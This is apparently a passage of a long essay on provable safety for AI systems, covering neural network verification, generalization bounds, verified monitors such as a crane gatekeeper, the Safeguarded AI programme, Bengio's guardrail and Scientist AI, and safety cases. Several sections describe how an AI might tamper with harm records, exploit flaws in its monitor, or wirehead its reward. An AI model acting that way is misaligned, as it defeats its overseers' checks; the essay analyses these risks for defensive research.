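The guarantee can be restored if the deployed system always adds numbers in the same known order and with the same precision, and if the verifier follows that order and allows for rounding. Alternatively, the network can use only whole numbers or similarly coarse values, which can remove the rounding differences. In both cases, the network's operators have to keep to the conditions of the proof.

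The competition also had to deal with rounding. Its earlier rules allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organizers decided that a counterexample would count against another tool's proof only if it satisfied the exact specification on a fixed version of the software. They acknowledge that for inputs extremely close to the boundary, the verdict still depends on the software that runs the network.

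### Bounds on average error

Generalization bounds apply to far larger networks than verifiers can handle. As with the bounds discussed earlier for image networks, the idea is that a model with a short description can't have memorized all its training data. For error rates, a standard form of the bound is

$$\text{error on new data}\;\le\;\text{error on training data}+\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

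where C is the length of the compressed model in bits, n is the number of independent training examples, and δ is the probability that an unlucky choice of training data makes the bound false. With a million bits, ten million documents and δ = 0.01, the added term is about 19 percentage points. With 100 million bits it is 186 points, so the bound is vacuous.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues obtained the first useful bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters, in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023). To make C small enough, they trained models whose parameters all depend on a much smaller set of numbers. The larger models were more compressible and had better bounds. However, models compressed this much write poor text.

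*Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (Lotfi, Kuang and Amos, 2024) counts tokens instead of documents. If the ten million documents contain ten billion tokens, the added term for a model of 100 million bits falls from 186 points to about 6. Tokens in the same document are not independent, so the formula above does not apply to them directly. The paper uses martingale theory, which covers sequences where each step may depend on the previous ones. Its bounds require much less compression and are useful for models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2.

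This guarantee applies to a model that people use, or a compressed version of it, and needs no assumption about the model's goals. But it limits only the average error in predicting text from the same source as the training data, so a model that accurately predicts harmful text has a low error by this measure.

Even if a bound limited the rate of harmful answers to 6%, a model that answers a million questions a day could give 60,000 harmful answers daily without violating it. The bound also wouldn't apply to users who try to provoke such answers, because they don't pick their questions at random from the training data. The newer bounds for models trained on tasks with checkable answers limit the rate of failure at a task, which is closer to what people care about, but they too are averages over tasks like those in training.

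### Compact proofs

The most direct way to prove a network's accuracy is to run the network on every possible input. Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for shorter proofs based on an understanding of how the network works. They studied very small transformers, with one attention layer, that find the largest number in a list.

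If each list has four whole numbers from 0 to 63, there are 16,777,216 possible lists. If the network works by attending to the largest number and copying it to the output, a proof can examine the two steps separately. It can compare how strongly the network attends to each number in each of the 4,096 ordered pairs, then check the copying for each of the 64 numbers. The researchers turn such an explanation into a program that reads the network's parameters and calculates a lower limit on its accuracy. If the explanation is wrong, the limit is still valid but low.

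A shorter proof gives a looser bound. The explanation it relies on leaves out many small effects that seem to have no pattern, so the proof has to assume the worst about each of them. Suppose the right answer leads by 0.5 points and ten ignored effects can each shift that lead by 0.1. In the worst case they add up to 1.0 and the proof fails, although ten unrelated shifts would typically add up to only about 0.3. Gross and colleagues call this problem compounding structureless errors and consider it a key obstacle. They suggest that future work might have to settle for guarantees about typical cases instead of worst cases.

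They found preliminary evidence that understanding shortens proofs, but they could do little to shorten the part about what the network outputs after attending to a number. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which also cites later work by Wu and Jaburi and their colleagues, presents the method mainly as a way to grade explanations, where a good explanation gives a tight bound and a short proof.

A compact proof guarantees more than local robustness does, because it covers accuracy over all of a task's inputs. But the task must have a right answer that a program can calculate, as finding the largest number does and giving harmless advice does not. The networks are also tiny, and in larger ones the effects that the proof ignores can add up over more layers.

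### Why the provable properties are weak

A theorem shows that the optimizing part of the Golden Handcuffs agent will not cause a simple kind of catastrophe before a mentor does. That is close to what people want from a safe system, but nobody has built the agent. For VGG-16, an existing image classifier, researchers can prove the narrower property that certain changes to certain photos don't change its label.

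Verification is limited by the difficulty of specifying properties as well as by computing power. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* predicts that people will eventually be able to verify individual properties of models with billions of parameters, but they would still have to write those properties down. Local robustness is popular partly because it is easy to specify. It requires the label to stay the same when the pixels barely change, which avoids having to define a stop sign in terms of pixels, something nobody can do. But a network can meet this requirement while mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Similarly, there is no formula for "never helps anyone build a weapon" that a verifier could apply to a language model's output.

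People can prove stronger properties when the inputs are physical quantities and the surroundings are simple. One set of problems in the 2026 competition concerns controllers for systems with two to six state variables. The task is to prove that once the system is in a safe state, it stays in one. This must hold for every state within set limits, not just near a few examples. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 cases, proving six and refuting six. These networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and each proof also requires a mathematical model of how the system moves. For the quadrotor in the table, that model is a small neural network trained to approximate the real physics. The proof establishes stable flight for the approximation, and Barwise's question of how well the model fits is still open.

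Verification could also help apply theorems about idealized agents by proving that a trained network satisfies their premises. For example, Nayebi's theorem about corrigible agents requires a limit on the error in every possible history, and a verifier suits this because it covers every input in a set. But the verifier would need a formula for the correct value of each action, and it would have to cover all the texts a model might read rather than only tiny changes to one text.

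## Placing verified checks around an unverified AI system

Nobody can write a formula for many of the properties people want from a language model. Some researchers therefore propose leaving the AI system unverified, putting a check between it and the world, and proving that the check stops dangerous actions.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues, among them Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, named this family of approaches *guaranteed safe AI*. These approaches combine three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

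Each component can be weak or strong:

| Component | Weak | Intermediate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | None, or a trained network that nobody can inspect | A model of causes and probabilities that experts have audited | A model proved to follow from the laws of physics |
| Safety specification | Examples of results that people liked or disliked | Written rules against particular harms | A complete account of what people want in every situation |
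| Verifier | Tests on selected cases | A bound on the risk that is certain to hold only with unlimited computation | A formal proof |

A strong verifier can't make up for a weak world model, because the verifier's proof is only about that model. Barwise's question of whether the model fits the world therefore applies here too. But the model is now a separate object that people can examine, whereas a trained network's assumptions about the world are hidden in its parameters.

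### Machines that demand a proof

In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro argued that provably safe systems are the only way to build AI that is as capable as people and still under human control. They built on *proof-carrying code*, an idea from the 1990s. A program's supplier sends a proof with it, and the recipient's computer checks the proof before running the program. Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one is usually quick, so the recipient doesn't have to trust the supplier. An AI system could supply programs, hardware designs or control commands in the same way.

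Tegmark and Omohundro would extend this to physical machines. Their examples include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, DNA synthesizers that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that work only in one place, for a limited time or until someone switches them off remotely. Sensors in the hardware would detect tampering and erase its secret keys. The proof checker would have to withstand suppliers trying to cheat it. Lean's kernel accepted a false proof in 2026, which shows that this is a real danger.

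### A crane that the AI cannot crash

Suppose an AI system drives a trolley along a crane's rail towards a fixed barrier. The trolley is d metres from the barrier and moves at v metres per second. Its brakes slow it by at least B = 2 metres per second every second, so it needs at most v²/(2B) metres to stop. Every half second (T = 0.5), the AI proposes an acceleration a, and a small program called a monitor accepts it only if

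$$d-\Big(vT+\tfrac12 aT^2\Big)\;\ge\;\frac{(v+aT)^2}{2B}$$

The left side is the trolley's distance from the barrier after half a second, and the right side is the distance it will then need to stop. If the condition fails, the monitor overrides the AI and applies the brakes. At 6 metres per second, the trolley needs 9 metres to stop. At that speed, the monitor lets it accelerate by 1 metre per second every second only if it is at least 13.7 metres from the barrier.

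The proof that the trolley never hits the barrier is short:

1. At the start, the trolley has enough room to stop.
2. If the monitor accepts a command, the condition ensures that there will still be enough room half a second later.
3. If it rejects the command, the trolley brakes. The distance it covers is no more than the reduction in its stopping distance, so it still has enough room.
4. The trolley therefore has enough room to stop at every step, whatever the AI proposes.

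The proof makes no assumptions about the AI, which could be a huge network or even one that is trying to cause a crash, but it does make assumptions about the crane. It assumes that the brakes can slow the trolley by 2 metres per second every second. If the rail is wet and they manage only 1.5, a trolley moving at 6 metres per second needs 12 metres to stop. If it starts braking 9 metres from the barrier, it hits the barrier at 3 metres per second. The proof also assumes that the sensors are accurate and that the AI can't change the monitor's software.

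Engineers can test these assumptions and leave a margin for error. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, describes the same arrangement of a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller. The plan also includes checking whether new observations agree with the world model. On the crane, such a check could detect weak brakes during an ordinary stop and lower the speed limit before an emergency.

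The stopping condition serves as a *certificate*, a compact mathematical object whose existence implies that the system is safe. Nobody could write one by hand for a power grid. Ammann hopes that AI can find such certificates, some of them neural networks, and that a small trusted program can check them. Checking a neural certificate is a task for neural network verifiers. Their recent successes with controllers were on small systems.

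### Harms that nobody can specify

A crash is easy to specify because the crane's model contains the distance to the barrier. It is also easy to require a DNA synthesizer to refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens. But a rule against making anything harmful would need a formula that separates harmful sequences from harmless ones, even for viruses that have never existed.

Specifying that a chatbot must never mislead people is harder still. A genuine photograph can mislead when someone shows it out of context, and the same answer may be harmless in a private message but harmful in a political speech. A specification would have to define "misleading" for every possible reader, and a world model would have to predict where each answer will be used.

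The difficulty can arise even when everything involved is software. One participant in an online debate about these proposals considered a program that must not trigger an unknown fault in an old database server somewhere on the internet. A sequence of ordinary requests might trigger the fault, so the specification would have to describe other people's servers, including faults nobody has found. The designers could forbid all network traffic, but many useful programs need it. Proving that a program is safe *from* the outside world is much easier, because its designers know what the program is supposed to do.

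### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson started that debate in 2024 with a critique of both proposals. The first objection was that proofs are about symbols, not physical things. Engineers used a formal verification tool on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the software was free of certain internal faults, not that the rover would land safely. By the figures Dickson cites, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. Perfect software would then cut the failure rate only from 50% to about 40%.

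Dickson also argued that models of the most worrying threats are far too weak. To prove that a new virus is harmless, one would have to predict its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Even a perfect model would need data on the body's starting condition. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1,400 terabytes of data. At that rate, a whole brain would take more than a billion terabytes.

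Dickson says an approximate model gives engineers an estimate of how often something will fail, not a guarantee. An estimate that a synthesizer will produce a dangerous pathogen 1% of the time is much less reassuring than a proof that it never will. Despite enormous investment in self-driving cars, nobody sells one with a proof that it won't crash.

Dickson's last objection is to the claim that anyone could check such proofs. A buyer can check a proof about a design, but can't easily check that the physical machine matches the design down to its transistors. The user of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all.

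### Omohundro's replies

Omohundro agreed with most of these points but not with the conclusion. He argued that nobody has to verify every possible system, because engineers can design systems that are easy to verify. The crane's monitor is an example, since its proof is feasible only because it doesn't have to cover the network that drives the trolley.

On modelling, Omohundro replied that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has formal models and rules for safe design. Others doubted that the physics helps much. They said that someone who knew only particle physics could not predict in detail how water freezes under pressure, because the useful approximations come from experiments with water. This objection is strong for biology, where a verifier cannot use the exact theory because nobody can calculate with it.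 It matters less for cranes and computer chips, because engineers have tested models of the parts they use.

Omohundro mainly wanted to protect infrastructure from AI, using software with no security holes, cryptography that withstands mathematical attacks and hardware that doesn't leak secrets. This aim was narrower than Dickson assumed, and none of these protections requires simulating the human body. Another reader made a similar point about DNA, since one can prove, without predicting what an arbitrary sequence does, that a machine won't produce listed pathogens.

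The narrower aim leaves part of the danger in place, because a hostile AI could avoid the protected systems and build its own elsewhere. Omohundro accepted that this problem could be huge, and expected the period before everyone used proven infrastructure to be the most dangerous.

Omohundro also argued that AI would make proofs easy to produce. Experts expected AI systems to prove theorems at a doctoral level by 2026, and Omohundro thought this would lead to a large number of safety applications. Dickson agreed that AI would help with proofs, but thought modelling and specification were the harder problems. Experts had already spent millions of hours on those, so Dickson expected decisive help only from a superhuman AI, by which time it would be too late.

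### What AI-written proofs have changed

AI systems now prove theorems well beyond what Omohundro's experts predicted, and they can write a program and its correctness proof together, as they did for lean-zip. Omohundro was right about the cost of proofs, which makes protecting infrastructure first far more practical than it was in 2024. In HACMS, an American military programme, formally verified components such as seL4 had already withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann writes that the effort of proving software correct used to scale badly with the size of the system, and cheap AI labour could remove much of that obstacle.

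Making proofs easier to produce doesn't resolve Dickson's objections about models and measurements. An AI can prove the crane's monitor correct in moments, but nobody can learn from the proof that the rail is wet. AI might also help scientists build better models of cells or epidemics, but that would take experiments and data, and skill at proving theorems isn't evidence that an AI would succeed at it.

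Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions, so people will have to check these most carefully. A reviewer who used to read a few pages of specification may now face thousands, written by AI systems that work much faster than people. The programme therefore funds tools that look for hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Ammann also recognizes the problem Dickson raised, that buyers need good reason to believe a proof is about the system they have received.

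### The Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, started the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with Dalrymple as its director. The programme has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a *gatekeeper*, a verified check like the crane's monitor.

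The programme has since cancelled its plan to develop specialized AI for this work. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. The programme moved the £18 million set aside for the plan into software tools for modelling and proof. It later dropped the planned second phase of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who remains as an adviser.

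In the new plan, from May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now focuses on making society more resilient. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A funding call that closed on 1 July 2026 invited one group of teams to build and verify critical components and another to attack them. This is a good way to find gaps like those testers found around earlier verified software.

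Safeguarded AI has thus moved towards Omohundro's position that infrastructure should come first. A verified firewall would make attacks harder, including attacks by AI, but it would not check whether an AI's decisions are safe. ARIA's original idea of a gatekeeper for powerful AI remains largely untested.

### Bounding the risk when nobody knows the right model

The crane's proof depends on one world model. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies a guardrail for cases where many models fit the data and nobody knows which is right. Before each action, the guardrail estimates the risk of harm and blocks the action if the estimate exceeds a threshold.

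One of the models, which are called theories, is assumed to be right, but which one is unknown. The average of their risk estimates may be far too low if the correct theory is in the minority. The highest estimate can't be too low, but some theories may assign a high risk to everything. The guardrail therefore uses the highest estimate from any theory that is still *plausible*. A theory is plausible if its current probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the more probable theories.

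Suppose three theories remain:

| Theory | Current probability | Predicted risk of harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.1% |
| B | 9% | 2% |
| C | 1% | 60% |

The average risk is 0.87%. With α = 0.05, only A and B are plausible, so the guardrail's estimate is 2%. Lowering α to 0.005 makes C plausible too and raises the estimate to 60%.

The main theorem states that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory τ\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step and for every action:

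$$P(\text{harm}\mid \tau^*)\;\le\;\max_{i\ \text{plausible}}P(\text{harm}\mid \tau_i)$$

The proof considers 1 divided by the true theory's current probability. Because the true theory generates the data, this quantity never rises on average, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability always exceeds α, which keeps the theory among the plausible ones. The highest risk estimate among the plausible theories then can't be lower than the true risk.

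Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for independent observations from a fixed source. After enough data, the theory for which probability times predicted risk is highest never predicts less than the true risk. But the theorem gives no bound on how much data is enough, and it doesn't cover an agent that learns as it acts, because such an agent keeps changing the source of its data.

Nobody has to write a formula for harm, which avoids part of the specification problem. The developers still need a source of data that is informative about harm, and Bengio and colleagues leave the design of that source to future work. Both results also assume realizability and exact Bayesian probabilities.

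Even when the first assumption is true, it can make the guardrail too cautious. With 1,024 equally probable theories and δ = 5%, α has to be below about 0.00005. A complex true theory would have a far lower prior probability, which is also a problem for Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, and α would have to be correspondingly smaller. Almost any theory that the data haven't completely ruled out then counts as plausible, including theories in which harmless actions are disastrous. The guardrail may never underestimate the risk but block nearly every action.

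### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The machine explodes if a single payout exceeds a limit, so pursuing high payouts conflicts with safety. The agent starts with 1,024 theories about the levers and plays up to 25 rounds.

Across 10,000 games, a guardrail with a very small α rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died and earned little. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and the machine often exploded. Guardrails with values in between performed about as well as averaging the theories' predictions, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

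With a large α, the guardrail overestimated the risk more often than the theorem requires. But Bengio and colleagues found that the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of an explosion. Its high overall rate of overestimates came from less dangerous actions, where overestimating matters much less.

Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many deaths when its threshold permitted actions with up to a 10% risk of death. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying at least once, so anyone setting the threshold has to consider how many actions the system will take.

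A real guardrail would also depend on accurate records. Suppose one theory correctly predicts when harm happens, and another predicts when someone records it. Their predictions match as long as the records are accurate, so accurate records can't show which theory is right. If an AI tampers with the records, the new data favour the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough α, both theories remain plausible until the first failure, so the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering if the right theory counts tampering itself as harm. Bengio and colleagues also warn that if a neural network estimates the risk, the agent may learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

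### LawZero's Scientist AI

Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists (Be Giant, *How to keep AI in check?*). It aims to build a predictor that could serve as such a guardrail. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally that this predictor, the Scientist AI, would be safe.

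The predictor estimates the probability that a statement in ordinary language is true. Its training data distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that it learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. The training never rewards it for the effects its answers have on the world. Separate code uses the predictor to estimate the risk that releasing an answer would cause harm, and withholds the answer if that risk is too high.

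A predictor is dangerous, in their definition, if its use behind this guardrail would still carry more than a set level of risk. The central theorem limits the probability that training produces one:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor})\;\le\;C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by their score on the training objective. For each group, they consider the fraction that would be dangerous if predictors were picked at random, as at the start of training. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest of these fractions, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the most that training can multiply the fraction within a group. If $R_{\text{shell}}$ were one in a billion and $C_{\text{bad}}$ were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

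These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured either quantity for a real system. If training always produced a dangerous predictor, $C_{\text{bad}}$ would be at least a billion in this example, and the bound would be vacuous. The inequality is little more than algebra, so the safety argument depends on the reasons for thinking that both quantities are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions, that very few predictors do this by chance, and that nothing in training directly favours them.

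Training can also favour a trait indirectly, as in the hitchhiking that Soubki and colleagues studied. $C_{\text{bad}}$ has to cover such accidental links between accuracy and danger, and arguing that they are weak does not measure their strength.

The theorem also measures danger by the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the training data, not by the truth, so a predictor can still count as safe if it misses a hazard that the data don't reveal. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, hostile inputs and any agent built on top of the predictor from the guarantee. They specify what preparing the training data must achieve but give no finished method for doing it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee, and says the team has proposed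 experiments to test those assumptions.

Bengio also wants to build an agent, and told 80,000 Hours that the same kind of mathematics can give it similar guarantees. Wiblin (2026), who conducted the interview, reports criticisms that the approach would be less solid in practice and may arrive too late to matter. Experiments on small predictors could provide evidence on the first criticism. The second depends on how quickly LawZero can build a competitive system, which no theorem about the predictor can establish.

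## Deciding how much weight a theorem can carry in a safety argument

LawZero's theorem limits the risk of a dangerous predictor only as far as its assumptions hold, so a company deciding whether to deploy the system would have to weigh the theorem alongside test results and other evidence. Engineers do this in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It usually starts from the events to avoid and the highest tolerable rate of each. To use a theorem in a safety case, assessors have to turn it into a degree of confidence.

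### Allowing for a flawed argument

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered reports that put a tiny probability on a disaster. Such a figure is right only if the report's argument is sound. If r is the reported risk, f is the chance that the argument is flawed, and d is the chance of disaster if it is flawed, then the total risk is

$$(1-f)\,r+f\,d$$

In their example, a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in 1,000 chance of disaster if it is. The total risk is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed, so lowering the report's figure would hardly reduce the total. A proof that the disaster is impossible would lower that figure to zero but leave the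 risk from a flawed argument unchanged.

The chance of a flaw in a safety argument is often larger than one in 1,000. A safety analysis of the RHIC, an American particle collider, used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be 0.3%, over a million times the reported risk. The collider had run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the case for its safety. The case treated the Earth's survival as evidence that such disasters are rare, but only people on surviving planets can look for evidence. The corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, so the conclusion still held.

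The same often happens in mathematics. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects many cases of wrong proofs and finds that the theorems usually turned out to be true. An assistant spent three years correcting David Hilbert's papers and repaired all but one without major changes to the theorems. The exception was a supposed proof of the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets. This evidence is anecdotal, and nobody has good figures for how often published proofs are wrong.

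A mistake in a proof may matter less than a false premise. A theorem is probably still true if its proof contains a slip, but even a true theorem may give no information about a deployed system that violates one of its premises.

Ord and colleagues recommend adding independent arguments. An analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider used three, each covering the case where the previous one fails. Current physics predicts that such black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep their electric charge, and the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays. If they were stable and uncharged, any that could consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed certain dense stars long ago. A safety case for an AI system could likewise combine a theorem, tests and a monitor, provided that no single mistake would undermine all three.

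### Ten premises at 95% each

Luke Muehlhauser's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (MIRI, 2013) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that a formal proof of 10,000 steps is as reliable as one of ten if the logic is consistent. Proof checkers prevent small chances of error from adding up across its steps, but they can't check a theorem's premises about the real world, and doubts about those premises do add up.

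Suppose a theorem has ten premises about a learned system, and assessors are 95% confident in each. If the premises are independent, the chance that they all hold is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Confidence in each premise | 5 premises | 10 premises | 20 premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% |

In the remaining 40% of cases, the system may still be safe, but that claim must rest on other evidence. If tests and monitoring would justify 90% confidence even when a premise fails, total confidence in safety is 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.9, or 96%. If they would justify only 50%, it is 80%.

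Premises about one system are rarely independent. If the developers have misunderstood their training process, several may fail together. With 95% confidence in each of ten premises, the chance that all ten hold is between 50% and 95%, however the doubts overlap. It is at least 50% because the chance that any premise fails can't exceed the sum of the ten 5% doubts, and at most 95% because all ten can't be more likely to hold than any one of them.

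Reading the proof may let assessors shorten the list of premises. For example, the safety theorem for the Golden Handcuffs agent does not need the true environment to be among the agent's hypotheses. If assessors had given that premise a 50% chance, removing it would double the probability they calculated.

### A premise that everyone knows is false

Many theorems about agents assume that the agent has unlimited computation or always chooses the best action. No engineered system meets either assumption, so that premise has a probability of zero, and the product of all ten probabilities is also zero, however likely the other nine premises are. The theorem covers only agents that are exactly optimal, so the premise still gets zero, rather than 80%, when the system is nearly optimal.

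Ord and colleagues ask whether a theory is adequate rather than correct. Newton's mechanics is false and can't predict how electrons behave in atoms, but it predicts many other things as precisely as people need. Physicists know where it is adequate because they have measured its errors and can calculate them from a better theory. Someone who wants to use a theorem about a perfect agent needs similar evidence of where the theorem is adequate.

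Assessors could use a version of the theorem with an error term, which replaces "the agent is optimal" with "the agent falls short of optimal by at most ε". That premise might be true. If the resulting bound is still useful, and assessors are 80% confident that the shortfall is small enough and 95% confident in each of the other nine premises, the probability that all ten hold is about one half.

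The other possibility is to test the theorem's conclusion on real systems. Richens and colleagues did this by recovering world models from agents that did not meet their theorem's premise. The evidence then comes from the experiment and extends only to systems and situations like those tested. The theorem is still useful for deciding what to measure.

### Software that is possibly perfect

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two protection systems, either of which can shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody claimed that it was free of faults. It was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup is much simpler and does not depend on software, so it might contain no design faults.

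If both systems were complex, assessors could not simply multiply their failure rates, because an unusual emergency may be difficult for both. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way round this for a simple backup. They multiply the probability that the main system fails on a given demand by the probability that the backup is *imperfect*, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. Whether the backup is perfect does not depend on which demand occurs, so difficult demands no longer matter. To be cautious, they also assume that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does. The probability of failure is then at most about

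$$C+P_A\times P_B$$

where $P_A$ is the main system's failure probability, $P_B$ is the probability that the backup is imperfect, and C covers faults that could affect both, such as a mistake in the safety requirements. With $P_A$ = 10⁻³, $P_B$ = 10⁻² and C = 10⁻⁵, the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 50,000 demands.

If better tests and proofs reduced $P_A$ and $P_B$ to 10⁻⁴ each, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵ because of C. British assessors often impose a *claim limit* of around 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, whatever the evidence, because some doubt about the requirements always remains.

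A correctness proof is good evidence that a backup is perfect but does not establish it, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible for $P_B$, the probability that the backup is imperfect, when the software has very strong evidence behind it. They illustrate the problem with an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in 2005, although other tanks still held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge was producing the right commands for the fuel pumps but could not send them. Another computer independently monitored the fuel level, but the warning system discarded its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that a monitor should check what matters for the safety of the whole aircraft, such as the fuel in each tank, rather than whether a component meets its own specification.

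Assessors' beliefs about $P_A$ and $P_B$ may also depend on each other. If the main system fails in testing, they may wonder whether its developers misunderstood the task, and therefore whether the backup's developers did too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues develop the approach further in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, for a backup that is only "quasi-perfect". Another method avoids the problem of dependent beliefs by multiplying the claimed bounds and adding the doubts. Someone who is 95% sure that $P_A$ is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% sure that $P_B$ is, can be at least 85% sure that the product is below 10⁻⁸.

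The same calculation can understate the risk for an AI system behind a verified monitor, such as the crane in the previous section, because Littlewood and Rushby assume that a flaw in the backup has no effect on how often the main system fails. This is reasonable for ordinary software, which doesn't look for flaws in its backup, but a capable AI might do so. Suppose it proposes a dangerous action once in 1,000 times while the monitor is sound, but always does so if the monitor has a flaw it can exploit. With a 1% chance of such a flaw, the risk is about 1%, whereas the calculation gives one in 100,000.

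A value for $P_B$ is also hard to justify. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating record of earlier similar systems. Verified kernels and compilers have such a record, but systems whose safety argument relies on a theorem about idealized agents do not.

### Guarantees and warnings

Assessors need more confidence in a theorem's premises when it guarantees that agents of a certain kind are safe than when it shows that they will do something harmful. Suppose assessors see a 10% chance that the premises all hold for their system. A guarantee would then add almost nothing to the safety case, but a theorem showing that such systems disable their off switches would mean a 10% chance of a serious problem, which is ample reason to run tests. Developers can also respond to a theorem of the second kind by deliberately breaking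 one of its premises, as Thornley does with the shutdown theorems.

This doesn't make every alarming theorem worth acting on. Ord and colleagues discuss the objection that their formula would forbid even dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for it to do so, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to cause a disaster. Likewise, a warning about AI deserves attention only if the harm could plausibly arise in the same way in a real system.

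Theorists often argue that if even an ideal agent fails at something, a real agent will fail too. This is correct when the failure comes from a limit that both agents share. If one door leads to lasting rewards and another to a trap with no exit, an agent with no information about which is which will enter the trap half the time, however fast it thinks. Leike points out that unlimited computation makes chess trivial, because a program can search every possible game, but an agent in an unknown environment still has to learn by acting. A weaker agent can't do better with the same information, but it may do better with more. People avoid cliffs because of reflexes and upbringing, and a language model has read about cliffs. The argument therefore applies only to a real agent that starts out equally ignorant.

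The argument fails when the ideal agent's problem comes from its strength. An ideal reward maximizer that can alter its own hardware will set its reward to the maximum, which researchers call *wireheading*. Leike wrote in 2016 that learning algorithms could not yet do this because they were not smart enough to understand their own architecture, but that the problem would grow as they became more capable. Today's models can edit code and tests, so a lack of skill offers much less protection. Whether they would tamper with their reward still depends on what training has taught them to pursue.

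The theorem that an agent exploring everything eventually destroys itself also depends on the agent exploring thoroughly. DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games, never scored in *Montezuma's Revenge* because its random moves almost never led to the first reward. A learner that explores this badly may never find an action that would destroy it.

### What impossibility theorems rule out

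*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists dozens of theorems and conjectures about what AI systems, or the people who control them, cannot do. Several of the safety results rest on Rice's theorem. For any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, the theorem rules out a program that can determine, for every program, whether it has that property. So no general test can tell in advance, for every program, whether it is harmful.

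But engineers don't need to judge every program, because they can choose one they can prove safe, as the developers of seL4 did. A gatekeeper can also refuse to run any program that comes without a proof. It will reject some harmless programs, but Rice's theorem doesn't prevent it from stopping every harmful program its specification covers.

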